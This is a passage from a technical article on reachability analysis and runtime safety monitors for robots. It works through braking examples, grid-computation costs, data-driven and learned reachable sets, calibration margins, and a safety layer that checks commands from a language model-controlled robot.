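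In the example of the robot and the walking person, the gap changes at rate −(v + w) and the robot's speed at rate u. A larger gap raises the value and a higher speed lowers it, so the worst disturbance is the person's top speed, w = 1.5, and the best control is full braking, u = −1. For any period no longer than the braking time, the solution is

V = g − (v + 1.5)T + T²/2

At 2 metres per second, braking takes 2 seconds and V = g − 5. V is therefore zero at a gap of 5 metres, the same gap that the simple braking calculation gave. The only information either calculation uses about the person is their top speed.

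The set D enters the computation only through the minimum in H. An exact model is the special case in which D contains a single value. The general theory, as Bansal and colleagues set it out, requires only that D be bounded and that f not change too abruptly with the state. The guarantee then covers the real system if the real disturbance always lies in D.

Making the disturbance set D too large does not make the robot less safe. A control strategy that prevents a collision under every disturbance in D also prevents one under every disturbance in a smaller set. The computed backward reachable set therefore contains the true one, so the robot avoids the true set by staying out of the computed one.

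Errors in the equations of motion can also go into D. The standard example in the tutorial by Bansal and colleagues is a car with a disturbance added to the rates of change of its position and heading. The guarantee covers the real car if it never departs from the equations by more than these disturbances allow. The tutorial also describes a quadrotor that learned to fly by trial and error under the supervision of a reachability analysis. The analysis used a crude model that treated the aircraft as a single moving point, but the quadrotor did not crash, and it backed away from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced. The software also compared its assumptions with observations and intervened more readily when they stopped matching.

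Reachability analysis can still be infeasible for a particular project, but people use the word "infeasible" for three different problems: nobody knows valid bounds, the computation is too large, or the bounds are so wide that the robot can hardly move. These problems have different remedies, and more exact modelling helps with only some of them.

### When nobody knows valid bounds

A reachability guarantee holds only under the models it assumes. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) defines the value function as separating states with a safe continuation from those in which collision is unavoidable "under the assumed models". If the model assumes that people move at no more than 1.5 metres per second, the guarantee does not cover someone jogging down the aisle towards the robot at 3. A robot that starts braking from 2 metres per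 second when the jogger is 5 metres away will collide with them after 1.1 seconds, while still moving at 0.9 metres per second.

Reachability analysis needs bounds on whatever is uncertain, but it is easy to use a prediction instead. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, protect a one-tenth-scale racing car by computing its reachable set while it drives. They describe reachability analysis as "quite adept at handling uncertainty", since the starting state, the disturbances and the car's parameters can all be ranges instead of single numbers. However, they assume that an opposing car keeps its speed and direction over the short period of the check. An opponent that brakes at 5 metres per second squared will be 0.6 metres behind its predicted position after half a second, which is more than the length of such a car. Letting the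 opponent's acceleration vary within limits fixes this, but it enlarges the set to avoid.

Reachability analysis can work without a map, at least among fixed obstacles. In the method that Bajcsy teaches, the robot treats every place it has not yet seen as an obstacle. As the robot moves and its sensors reveal free space, the software removes that space from the collision set and enlarges the safe region. The guarantee requires no prior knowledge of where the walls are, but it assumes that the surroundings are static and that the sensors make no mistakes within their field of view.

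Many physical quantities have known bounds. No sprinter has ever exceeded about 12.5 metres per second, so a robot that allows for this speed will not underestimate how fast a person on foot can move. Perception errors are harder to bound, because a neural network that looks for people in camera images may miss a person altogether, and no law of physics limits how often this happens. Engineers can estimate bounds from recordings, for example by checking that a model's reachable sets contain every measured run (reachset conformance) or by building the sets directly from data, but these bounds may not hold in situations the recordings don't cover.

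### When the computation is too large

With 100 points per variable, the grid method needs 100ⁿ cells for n variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a problem with three variables and about a million cells in 102 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, or about a tenth of a microsecond per cell. The table applies that rate to other grids, at four bytes per value. The times are rough, and too low for the larger grids because each cell takes more work with more variables.

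| State variables | Grid cells | Memory for one copy | Time at 0.1 microseconds per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes | 1 millisecond |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 gigabytes | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 28 hours |

The last two rows would not fit in the card's 20 gigabytes of memory anyway. A coarser grid is much faster to compute. Weekly and Bayen solved a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, and in 0.22 seconds with 51. But 31 points along a 15-metre aisle are half a metre apart, which is a lot for a robot that has to stop within centimetres of a shelf. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that "we only move the constants", meaning that the exponential growth remains.

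Solver speed matters to whether reachability analysis needs an exact model. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours computing a backward reachable set before a mission, and the robot then looked up the answers. If the floor was wet or a new obstacle appeared, the stored set was out of date. A solver that takes a tenth of a second or less can recompute the set using the current obstacles and the current estimate of the floor's grip. On a small computer built for robots, Weekly and Bayen's solver updated a three-variable set 35 times a second, with 51 points per variable. Their closed-loop demonstration was a simulation in which six quadcopters decided which of them should fly to each wildfire in shifting wind. They leave for future work a more direct test, in which a robot relies on the recomputed set for its safety while disturbances change mid-mission.

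Recomputing the whole set is often unnecessary. Bajcsy reports computation times for a car-like robot with four state variables that discovers its surroundings as it drives. Computing the set from scratch took 51.7 seconds, starting from the previous solution took 12.5 seconds, and updating only the states that the new observations affected took 0.9 seconds. Starting from the previous solution never makes the safe region larger than it should be, so it doesn't reduce safety, but it can make the region too small, which restricts the robot's movement unnecessarily.

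Another remedy is to split the system into parts. If six variables separate into two groups of three, the grid shrinks from a trillion cells to two million. Bansal and colleagues report that some systems split without any error, including a quadrotor model with six variables and another with ten. Where the parts affect each other, engineers can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in the other. The computation then ignores what the designers know about that variable and assumes the worst, which shrinks the safe region.

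Neural networks can replace the grid. Derajić trained them to represent safety functions for robots with up to 13 state variables. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, learned value functions for test problems with up to 80 state variables. They also trained a safety filter for a racing car on sensor inputs with over 16,000 numbers, and it avoided collisions on a physical radio-controlled car without further training. These results are evidence that reachability analysis can handle realistic robots. But a trained network only approximates the solution, and a small error near the boundary of the safe set can make an unsafe state appear safe.

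Derajić limits the effect of network errors by writing V as ℓ minus a nonnegative correction, which is possible because the variational inequality ensures that V never exceeds ℓ. The robot computes ℓ directly from the obstacles it has detected, and the network learns only the correction. A state inside a detected obstacle can therefore never be classified as safe, however large the network's error. The network could still misclassify as safe a robot that is 1.9 metres from a shelf, moving at 2 metres per second, and needs 2 metres to stop.

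The number of grid cells has little to do with how exact the model is. For a machine with six variables, a perfect model would need the same trillion cells as a rough one.

### When the bounds are too wide

A robot that assumes people could be sprinting anywhere will be safe but slow. Suppose the warehouse robot can see people up to 8 metres away, and someone may be approaching from just beyond that distance. To stop before contact, the robot needs a gap of v²/2 + Wv, where v is its own speed and W is the top speed it assumes for people. The table leaves out reaction time.

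| Assumed top speed of the obstacle | Gap needed at 2 m/s | Fastest safe speed with an 8-metre view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s (a shelf) | 2 m | 4.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 5 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 3 m/s (jogging) | 8 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 12.5 m/s (a record sprint) | 27 m | 0.6 m/s |

The last row is valid for every person, but few warehouse managers would accept it. Hidden people have a similar effect. If someone might step out from behind a shelf one metre ahead, the robot must slow to about 0.6 metres per second, even assuming that people only walk.

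Bajcsy shows the same problem with recorded traffic. A robot car that guards against anything another driver might do abandons a lane merge. A second version adjusts the range of actions it guards against according to how well its model of the other driver fits that driver's behaviour, and completes the merge. Its guarantee is weaker, because a driver who has behaved predictably for ten seconds can still swerve in the eleventh, when the car has already narrowed that range.

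Fixing this complaint usually worsens the one about invalid bounds, and vice versa. Raising W from 1.5 to 3 covers joggers, but it also increases the gap the robot needs at 2 metres per second from 5 metres to 8. Lowering W lets the robot move faster but no longer covers joggers. Better knowledge can help with both problems, such as knowing that people in the warehouse obey a rule against running.

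### Monitors that compute reachable sets

Many monitors perform reachability analysis, so monitoring is not always a replacement for it, as the objection assumes. SOTER's decision module relies on reachable sets computed from the drone's equations of motion. The remark by Desai and colleagues about an "explicit representation" therefore applies to their own drone. They don't need a model of the advanced controller's code, but they do need the set of all commands it might issue. That set is also a bounded model, but of software instead of people. If engineers assume accelerations of up to 1 metre per second squared and the controller can command 2, the theorem no longer applies.

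Musau and colleagues use reachability in the same role. Their Simplex system computes the set of positions the racing car could reach under the latest command from its untrusted controller. If that set touches an obstacle or the opponent's reachable set, the safe controller takes over. Bajcsy calls the sign of V a safety monitor.

Reachability analysis is easier at runtime, although it still needs bounds. The computation can start from the measured state, needs to cover only nearby obstacles, and can use bounds that fit current conditions, such as how much grip the floor has that day.

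### What a monitor can promise without a model

Suppose a monitor receives distance readings and uses no assumptions about what may happen next. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second, and the latest reading is 10 metres. The readings so far are the same whether the aisle will stay empty for a minute or a forklift will cut across it in half a second, so the monitor must give the same output in both cases. If it lets the robot continue, it misses the forklift. If it raises an alarm, it must also raise one at every other reading, so the robot can never leave its dock. The monitor can distinguish the two cases only with an assumption about forklifts, such as a top speed or a closed gate.

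*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that warns about every input makes a neural network safe but reduces its performance. Runtime monitoring, like reachability analysis, can therefore be too cautious.

A model-free monitor can still report accurately that a rule has been broken, which is nearly enough for some software. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) describes classical enforcement as changing a system's behaviour only once the observed run would start to violate the rule. A program about to delete a protected file can be stopped at that point without harm, but a robot about to touch a shelf can't stop instantly because it has momentum.

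As the F-16 case showed, an alarm also needs a response. For this, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a sequence of inputs guaranteed to keep the system safe from then on. Establishing such a guarantee requires some knowledge of how the system responds to its inputs.

A monitor without equations of motion can offer only a statistical guarantee. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* proposes a monitor that groups similar data points into boxes and compares new inputs with them. The guarantee covers how confidently the monitor can classify an input as safe and how likely it is to be able to classify a future input confidently. These probabilities carry over to a new building only if the inputs there resemble the original data.

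Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a different kind of statistical result for a monitor that picks a controller to suit conditions such as the weather. After n training runs, the monitor's failure probability exceeds that of the best monitor of the same type by an amount that shrinks roughly as log n/√n. The proof assumes that the failure probability depends on the observed conditions through a logistic function, a standard S-shaped curve. The theorem does not guarantee a low failure probability, because even the best monitor may fail often. If every controller fails in one run out of ten in heavy rain, the monitor may too. For such cases the design includes a verified fail-safe controller, but verifying it requires a model. The training runs also used a driving simulator, which is a detailed model of cars and roads.

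Statistical guarantees are useful, particularly for cameras and neural networks, where nobody can state a firm limit on the error. However, they cover most cases similar to those in the data, while a reachability guarantee covers every case within its bounds, including cases that have never occurred.

### The version of the objection that survives

One reasonable objection is that in some surroundings, no bound is both certain to hold and tight enough for the robot to do its job. This is probably true of a station concourse at rush hour, where people run and where pillars and other passengers hide them until they are close, but probably not of a fenced warehouse aisle. Whether the objection applies depends on the place and the task, so engineers have to measure how people move and how much the robot can slow down and still be useful.

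A monitor that must prevent every collision needs the same bounds as the analysis, so replacing the analysis with a monitor doesn't remove this difficulty. But a monitor can detect during the mission that a bound has failed, which an analysis completed beforehand cannot. Suppose the warehouse robot's bounds are based on people walking, and its scanner detects someone jogging towards it at 3 metres per second from 8 metres away. If the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, it has just enough room to stop, provided it brakes at once and the jogger doesn't speed up.

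## Reachable sets built from bounds, data and learned models

Engineers can't tell by inspecting a gearbox how far a robot's acceleration will deviate from the command, so they use several methods that work from data. Reachset conformance keeps a simple model and widens its uncertainty bounds until it covers all the recorded behavior. Data-driven reachability uses every model consistent with the recordings instead of fitting one. A learned value function is a neural network that estimates from sensor readings how close the robot will come to a collision.

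### Widening a simple model

Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, call a model *reachset conformant* if, in every recorded test, each measurement lies in the model's reachable set for that moment. The engineer supplies a simple model and recordings of commands and measurements, and chooses where uncertainty may enter, for example as a disturbance to the motion or as sensor error. A program then finds the smallest uncertainties that make the model conformant.

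Suppose the simple model of the warehouse robot is that full braking removes exactly 1 metre per second of speed every second. Engineers record many braking runs from a known speed. The measured speed differs from the prediction by up to 0.05 metres per second after one second, 0.07 after two and 0.11 after three. Let the disturbance change the speed by up to p in each second, and let the sensor be wrong by up to q. Disturbances add up over time and sensor errors don't, so after k seconds the reachable set extends kp + q to either side of the prediction. Conformance requires:

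p + q ≥ 0.05

2p + q ≥ 0.07

3p + q ≥ 0.11

Many pairs satisfy this. For example, q = 0.11 and p = 0 do, but they make the set needlessly wide after one second. The program therefore minimizes the total width over the three moments, 6p + 3q on each side, and finds p = 0.03 and q = 0.02. Minimizing such a sum under inequalities of this form is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of inequalities.

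If the widened model covers everything the real robot can do, any collision that is impossible in the model is also impossible for the robot. But as Lützow and Althoff (2024) point out in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, conformance can be checked only for recorded runs. To see how well a fitted model covers new runs, they fitted the uncertainties to 84 short recordings from an automated road vehicle and tested the result on 304 new, longer ones. The reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements, or 93.6% when the program also had to estimate properties of the vehicle, such as its wheelbase.

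Making the uncertainties 20% larger raised the figures to 99.2% and 97.6%. To contain every measurement, Lützow and Althoff had to make the uncertainties three times as large, which they attribute to outliers in the data. Engineers then have to decide whether an outlier is a sensor glitch, which they can delete, or a rare event that the robot must be able to survive.

### How many recordings are enough

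Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, calculate how likely a fitted model is to cover a new run. If the program fits d numbers to n recorded runs, this probability is on average at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

The braking example has two fitted numbers, p and q, so with 99 runs the probability that a new run stays inside the fitted sets is at least 98%. The run that was off by 0.05 after one second and the run that was off by 0.11 after three determine p and q, and deleting any other run would leave both numbers unchanged. A new run can fall outside the fitted sets only if it would be one of the two runs that determine p and q for all 100. If all the runs come from the same conditions, each is equally likely to be one of those two, so the probability that the new run falls outside is at most 2 in 100.

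That figure is an average over all the data sets the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set could do worse. A second formula accounts for this risk. For a pendulum model with five fitted numbers, 500 runs are enough to conclude, with more than 99.9999% confidence, that the model covers a new run with a probability of at least 95%. Raising that probability to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

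Lützow and colleagues also tested the method on measurements from a large industrial robot arm. With 200 runs and seven fitted numbers, the first formula gives coverage of about 97%, and the models covered 98% of new runs. Each run lasted only half a second, so at 2% per run, about 144 of the 7,200 half-seconds in an hour would fall outside the model on average. Most of these deviations would be harmless, since a measurement just outside a reachable set is not a collision. But no realistic number of recordings could reduce the rate to one deviation in a million hours.

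The new runs in this test were excerpts from the same 34 recorded trajectories, so the test could not measure how well the model would perform on a different task. Lützow and colleagues say their guarantees do not hold under changed operating conditions. For example, if engineers record a robot only on dry floors, the 98% figure does not apply to wet floors.

Reachset conformance also transfers only some kinds of safety rule from the model to the real robot. It is enough for collision avoidance, which depends on the states the robot can reach at each moment. But a rule such as "once the robot starts braking, it must not speed up again" depends on the order of states, and a reachset-conformant model may be unable to reproduce the real sequence. In the experiments, such models reproduced none of the new runs from start to finish. A stricter condition, trace conformance, requires the model to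 reproduce each whole recorded run, and it made the reachable sets hardly any larger.

### A conformant model that led to an unstable arm

Liu and colleagues show how a model can fit all its data and still mislead a designer. They recorded a six-joint robot arm for 33 minutes and treated every sample, taken every 4 milliseconds, as the start of a new test, which gave them almost half a million tests per joint. They then fitted six models. The simplest described only the arm's motion, while the most detailed also included the software that estimates joint speeds and the short delay before commands take effect.

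The program widened each of the six models as far as necessary to make it conform to the recordings. For the first joint, the simplest model needed a disturbance of up to 2.2 radians per second squared in the acceleration, and the most detailed one needed 0.76.

The team then used each model to design a controller to keep the arm close to its planned path. The models without the delay led to controllers that reacted too strongly and made the real arm unstable. For the first joint, the simplest model produced a controller tuned to react five times as fast as the one used for the recordings. In that model, a faster reaction always reduces the error, but on the real arm each correction arrives late, so a strong one can make the error worse. The recordings came from a gentler controller and did not show this effect.

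To deal with this, Liu and colleagues repeatedly run the new controller, add its recordings to the data, refit the model and redesign the controller, until a run produces no measurements outside the reachable sets. The most detailed model passed this test on the first attempt. For most joints, the models without the delay had no solution in the second round, because the disturbances they now needed were too large. The procedure therefore identified the bad models only after the real arm had become unstable. The team acknowledges that testing unstable behaviour on purpose could endanger the robot and its operator.

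### Using every model that fits the data

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) computes reachable sets from recorded data without fitting a model. Its basic version assumes that the robot is linear, so that the next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u the command and w noise within known limits. The matrices A and B are unknown, and because of the noise, many pairs of matrices are consistent with the data. The method computes a set that contains all of these pairs, and then a reachable set that covers the behaviour of every pair. The true pair is among them, so the computed reachable set contains the true one. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) justifies the extra work on the grounds that any single fitted model might be wrong.

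A case with one state variable shows the steps. Let the state be the robot's speed v, measured every 0.1 seconds. The next speed is a·v + b·u + w, where a and b are unknown and w lies between −0.02 and 0.02. Engineers have two recordings:

- Rolling at 1 metre per second without throttle, the robot slows to 0.97.
- Starting from rest at full throttle (u = 1), it reaches 0.10.

The first recording means that a = 0.97 − w, so a lies between 0.95 and 0.99. By the same reasoning, the second puts b between 0.08 and 0.12. Together these form the set

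[a b] = [0.97 0.10] + β₁[0.02 0] + β₂[0 0.02]

where β₁ and β₂ may each take any value from −1 to 1. Such a set is a *matrix zonotope*, a central matrix plus several fixed matrices, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1.

For longer recordings, let the columns of X hold the recorded states, those of U the commands and those of X₊ the states one step later. Every consistent [A B] then lies in

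(X₊ − W)·[X; U]⁺

where W is the matrix zonotope of all possible noise and the raised plus sign stands for a pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by the recorded states and commands. This works only if the recordings vary enough. If the throttle was always at half when the speed was 1, nobody can separate the effect of the throttle from that of the speed.

Suppose the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and applies full throttle. Its reachable speeds after one step range from 0.95 × 2 + 0.08 − 0.02 = 1.96 to 0.99 × 2 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 2.12. After another step at full throttle, the range is 1.92 to 2.24. A single model with a = 0.97 and b = 0.10 would give 2.02 to 2.06 after the first step. If the true values are a = 0.98 and b = 0.11, the robot may reach 2.09, which is outside that range.

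Better recordings shrink the set. If the robot also rolls without throttle at 2 metres per second and slows to 1.95, a lies between 0.965 and 0.985, because the same noise causes half as much uncertainty in a at twice the speed. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* introduces constrained matrix zonotopes, which add equations linking the β factors and so exclude some models that an ordinary matrix zonotope includes.

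The guarantee fails if the noise exceeds its assumed limit. If the noise in the first recording was really 0.05, then a is 0.92, which is outside the computed range, and the two recordings do not reveal the error. More recordings may reveal it, because the ranges derived from different recordings may not overlap.

### Checking a language model's commands

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to robots steered by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In each cycle, GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its distance readings and the distance to the goal as text, and returns speeds and turning rates for the next few steps. Before the robot moves, a safety layer computes the reachable sets for this plan. If any set overlaps an obstacle, the layer adjusts the commands step by step in the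 direction that separates the two. If the layer finds no safe version in time, the robot keeps to its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

These robots have nonlinear dynamics because the effect of driving forward depends on the heading, so the layer fits a linear model around the planned command and adds three margins. These cover the noise, the mismatch between the linear model and the recordings, and states that lie between recorded ones. The last margin is Lδ/2 on each side. The *Lipschitz constant* L limits how much the next state can change per unit change in the current state or command. The covering radius δ is the greatest distance from any possible state and command to the nearest recorded example. If L is 2 and δ is 0.05, the margin is 0.05 on each side.

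The safety proof works one cycle at a time. The robot starts in a state from which it can brake safely. In each later cycle, it either adopts a new plan that ends in a stop and has passed the check, or continues with an earlier plan that meets both conditions.

Hafez and colleagues recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty area. They then tested the system on a small two-wheeled robot in two simulated settings, a field of blocks and a furnished house, and on a small physical car in a laboratory. For one step, the check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. OpenAI's usage limits allowed about 1.5 new plans per second, so the check was not the main source of delay. No collisions occurred in any of the six combinations of obstacles and plan lengths. An alternative safety filter that looked only one step ahead had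 to stay 0.5 metres from obstacles, compared with 0.1 metres for the new method, and still allowed some collisions. The paper doesn't state the number of runs, so these results don't give a failure rate.

The proof assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot detects all of them at once. It also requires valid limits for L and δ, which the team estimated from the recordings. An estimate of L can easily be too low, because the steepest response may occur between the recorded states. For a small robot on a uniform floor, 600 recorded steps may be enough. Its behaviour doesn't depend on its position, so the data only has to cover heading, speed and turning rate, and 600 well-spread steps cover the combinations of about eight values of each. For a machine with ten variables, covering the combinations of just two values of each takes 1,024 steps. The method needs no equations, but the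 number of recorded steps it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the classical method's grid does.

### Value functions learned from sensor readings

Conformance and data-driven reachability describe how the robot moves but rely on other software to supply the obstacles. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) wanted a filter that works directly from sensor readings, in places the robot has never been and with any controller. They used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, fitted with a lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

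A full model of four legs on rough ground would have too many variables for a grid, so the team used a model with only a position and a heading, controlled through forward speed and turning rate. They treated whatever this model leaves out, such as slipping feet, as a disturbance. They generated 1,000 random environments with up to ten round obstacles each, and used a classical grid solver to compute the Hamilton-Jacobi value function for each. Then they trained a neural network to predict the value from the robot's state, a lidar scan and a limit on the disturbance. The value is again the smallest distance to an obstacle, in metres, under the best control and the worst disturbance.

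While the robot walks, the software compares the robot's position with the one the simple model predicted from two seconds earlier. It uses the differences to set the limit on the disturbance. If the predicted value is above a threshold, the filter passes the controller's command on unchanged. Otherwise, it picks the command closest to the original that should keep the value from falling.

Each entry in the table is the share of 100 simulated runs that ended in a collision. Each run had four random obstacles, an altered payload and altered floor friction. Calibration, the second component tested, raises the threshold to allow for errors in the network.

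| Controller | No filter | Full filter | Without calibration | Without disturbance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the goal | 80% | 8% | 55% | 79% |
| Plans a path around obstacles | 28% | 0% | 9% | 22% |
| Learned, built for speed | 25% | 9% | 19% | 35% |

The filter prevented most collisions, but without the disturbance estimate, the fast controller was less safe with the filter than without it. The fast controller's own safety system had a collision rate of 20%. The full filter also slowed the robot. With the controller that heads straight for the goal, the average speed in successful runs fell from 1.70 to 1.04 metres per second.

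On the physical robot, Lin and colleagues tested five controllers ten times each on a course with walls and round obstacles. There were 31 collisions in 50 runs without the filter and 1 with it. When an oil-soaked tarpaulin was placed in front of the first obstacle, there were 48 collisions without the filter and 9 with it. A failure rate of almost one in five is too high for a robot working near people, although the floor was deliberately made hazardous.

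Cameras are harder to model than lidar because an image depends on light and weather as well as on distances. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) studied a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. They used a flight simulator to produce the image for each position, at three times of day and with clear or overcast skies. From these samples, a neural network learned the backward reachable set, which contains all the states from which the controller eventually steers the aircraft off the runway. Because the set depends on how the controller actually behaves, it excludes states where the controller misreads the image but still stays on the runway. The set also depends on the simulator, so it cannot account for glare that the simulator never produces.

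Some hazards are hard to express as a distance. In 2025, Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy proposed computing reachability in a *latent space*, a compressed description of camera images that a neural network learns from recordings. A learned world model predicts how this description changes when the robot acts. People label the recorded images that show a failure, such as the contents of a bag spilling out, and a value function estimates whether the robot can still avoid a failure. This extends reachability analysis to failures that nobody can describe with equations. But both the model of motion and the definition of failure now come from data, so if no recording shows a bag tearing, the world model has no data from which to predict it.

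### Testing a learned value function after training

A grid solver stops with an error message when it lacks enough memory, but a neural network outputs a number for any input, even a scan unlike anything in its training data. It is impossible to tell from the number alone whether it is wrong, so researchers usually measure the network's errors after training and add a margin.

In the simplest version of this procedure, *conformal prediction*, engineers take 99 fresh examples whose true values they can compute and record how much the network overestimates each one. If the next example comes from the same conditions, the chance that its error is the largest of all 100 is at most 1 in 100. Adding the largest of the 99 errors to the threshold therefore covers the next example with a probability of at least 99%, averaged over the examples that engineers might have drawn. This guarantee requires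 no assumptions about how the network works.

Lin and colleagues used ten million examples, which made the chance of an unrepresentative sample negligible. They needed a margin of 0.22 metres to limit harmful overestimates to 10% of examples, 0.49 metres for 1%, and 0.99 metres for 0.1%. They chose 0.49 metres. The 0.99-metre margin would be useless in a corridor 1.5 metres wide. No point there is more than 0.75 metres from a wall, so an accurate value would never exceed the margin and the filter would always intervene.

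Lin and colleagues ran into trouble in narrow corridors, where the calibration made the robot too cautious. They switched it off there and ignored all lidar readings outside a quarter-circle in front of the robot. They believe the second change was necessary because the training environments had scattered obstacles and no walls. The robot therefore had no calibrated margin in the surroundings that differed most from its training data. The team acknowledges that the guarantee does not carry over directly from the validation data to the real world.

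Even in familiar surroundings, the share of runs that fail can differ from a 1% error rate per example. The examples are randomly selected states, but a robot does not visit states at random. If its controller heads straight for the goal until the filter intervenes, the robot goes further into states where the network overestimates safety, because the filter intervenes too late there. A single run also contains many states, any of which the network may misjudge.

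Testing complete runs avoids this problem but requires many runs. If n independent runs produce no failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table's 100 collision-free simulated runs are therefore compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, under the conditions in which the robot will work. Engineers would have to repeat these tests after retraining the network.

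Another remedy is to retrain the controller on the failures that testing finds. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with images that lead the aircraft off the runway, then search again because retraining may introduce new failures. Like the repeated fitting of the robot arm, this corrects only the errors the search has found.

The robot can also keep checking its bounds while it works, as the four-legged robot does when it estimates the disturbance. This lets the filter react to an unexpected oily floor, but with a delay, because each estimate covers two seconds of motion. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 4 metres in that time. Lin and colleagues list this delay among the causes of the remaining collisions.

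## Monitors that look ahead or check the model's assumptions

The four-legged robot uses a value function that engineers trained in advance, and estimates only the disturbance while it walks. A monitor can do much more of the work at runtime by computing a reachable set from the robot's current state for only the next second or so. Unlike a monitor trained purely on observations, it still needs a model, but the model only has to be accurate near that state and over that short time.

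### One second at a time

Musau and colleagues use a monitor on a small racing car that computes, twenty times a second, where the car could be during the next second under the latest command. Each computation has a limit of 25 milliseconds. The monitor starts with ten time steps and encloses the possible states at each step in a box. The boxes are larger than the true set of states, so a box that touches a wall may be a false alarm. If enough time remains, the monitor halves the step length and computes tighter boxes. Each finished round covers every state possible under the model, so a slow computer makes the monitor more cautious without making it less safe.

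On the car's own computer, the calculation took about 10 milliseconds on average and almost never overran. On a laptop running the simulations, it took about 15 milliseconds and overran in almost 3% of cycles.

The team simulated three controllers in 12 settings each, with different speeds, obstacles and numbers of cars. Each setting had five one-minute runs. The table shows the total number of runs with a collision.

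| Controller | Alone | With monitor and safe controller |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the middle of the track | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The last row is surprising because all ten collisions happened at 0.5 metres per second with one opponent on the track, where the controller had none on its own. The opponent also drove at 0.5 metres per second, while the safe controller drives at no more than 0.3 and stops within half a metre of an obstacle. The opponent may have run into the slower car, but the results don't show whether it did.

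Nobody had verified the safe controller, so a correct prediction did not guarantee a successful rescue. A one-second check also leaves open whether the car can still avoid a collision after that second. When the team made the monitor look much further ahead, the remaining collisions disappeared, but the safe controller then drove far more of the time. (The other controller got the car back only after 1.5 seconds of commands that passed the check.)

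Musau and colleagues also measured how an inexact model affected the share of time the neural network drove the car. The network drove 80% of the time with no uncertainty in the car's parameters, 76% when the monitor allowed for errors of 15%, and only 45% when the monitor allowed for errors of 30%. When the car also had to estimate its own position from its sensors, the figures were 77%, 65% and 42%. For this car, reachability analysis worked well even with a moderately inexact model, but became a serious hindrance when the model was poor.

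### Keeping a verified region within reach

A monitor can extend its guarantee beyond the next second if the robot has somewhere safe to go. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan) uses a safe controller that works reliably in a small region. For two drones, this region contains states close to hovering at a fixed distance from each other, and the drones may leave it as long as they can get back.

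A hundred times a second, the software computes the reachable set for the next second under the safe controller. The whole set must lie inside the small region at some moment in that second. If the advanced controller's command could violate this condition, the software replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it. The published algorithm does not check for collisions on the way back to the region, so engineers would have to add that check where obstacles could be in the way.

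The method is fast because it simulates only the extremes. Consider the warehouse robot braking from 2 metres per second, 8 metres from a person. Its brakes remove between 0.8 and 1 metre per second of speed every second, and the person may walk towards it or away from it at up to 1.5 metres per second. The smallest gap after one second comes from the weakest brakes and a person walking towards the robot:

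8 − 1.6 − 1.5 = 4.9 metres

The largest gap comes from the strongest brakes and a person walking away:

8 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 8 metres

The speed is between 1 and 1.2 metres per second. These limits form a box that contains every possible state. The box also contains some impossible states, such as the smallest gap together with the lowest speed, which makes the check conservative. Systems whose equations can be separated into increasing and decreasing effects are called *mixed monotone*. For these systems, one simulation with twice the usual number of variables gives the whole box.

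The two drones flew in a vertical plane, and their motion takes eight variables to describe. Their on-board computers found the reachable set in under 5 milliseconds. In a test flight, an unsafe controller steered both drones toward the same point, and the software kept them apart. But the method also evaluates every corner of the box, and eight variables give 256 corners. A third drone would add five variables and raise the number of corners to 8,192.

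The software also assumed that nothing could disturb a drone's horizontal acceleration by more than 0.0000005 metres per second squared. A push equal to the weight of one gram would accelerate a 700-gram drone almost 30,000 times as much. The flight shows that the calculation is fast enough, but the real disturbances almost certainly exceeded this limit, so the guarantee did not cover the flight.

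### A stored plan instead of a verified safe controller

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify a safe controller at all. Their decision module always holds a plan, which is a list of commands that it has already checked. At each time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
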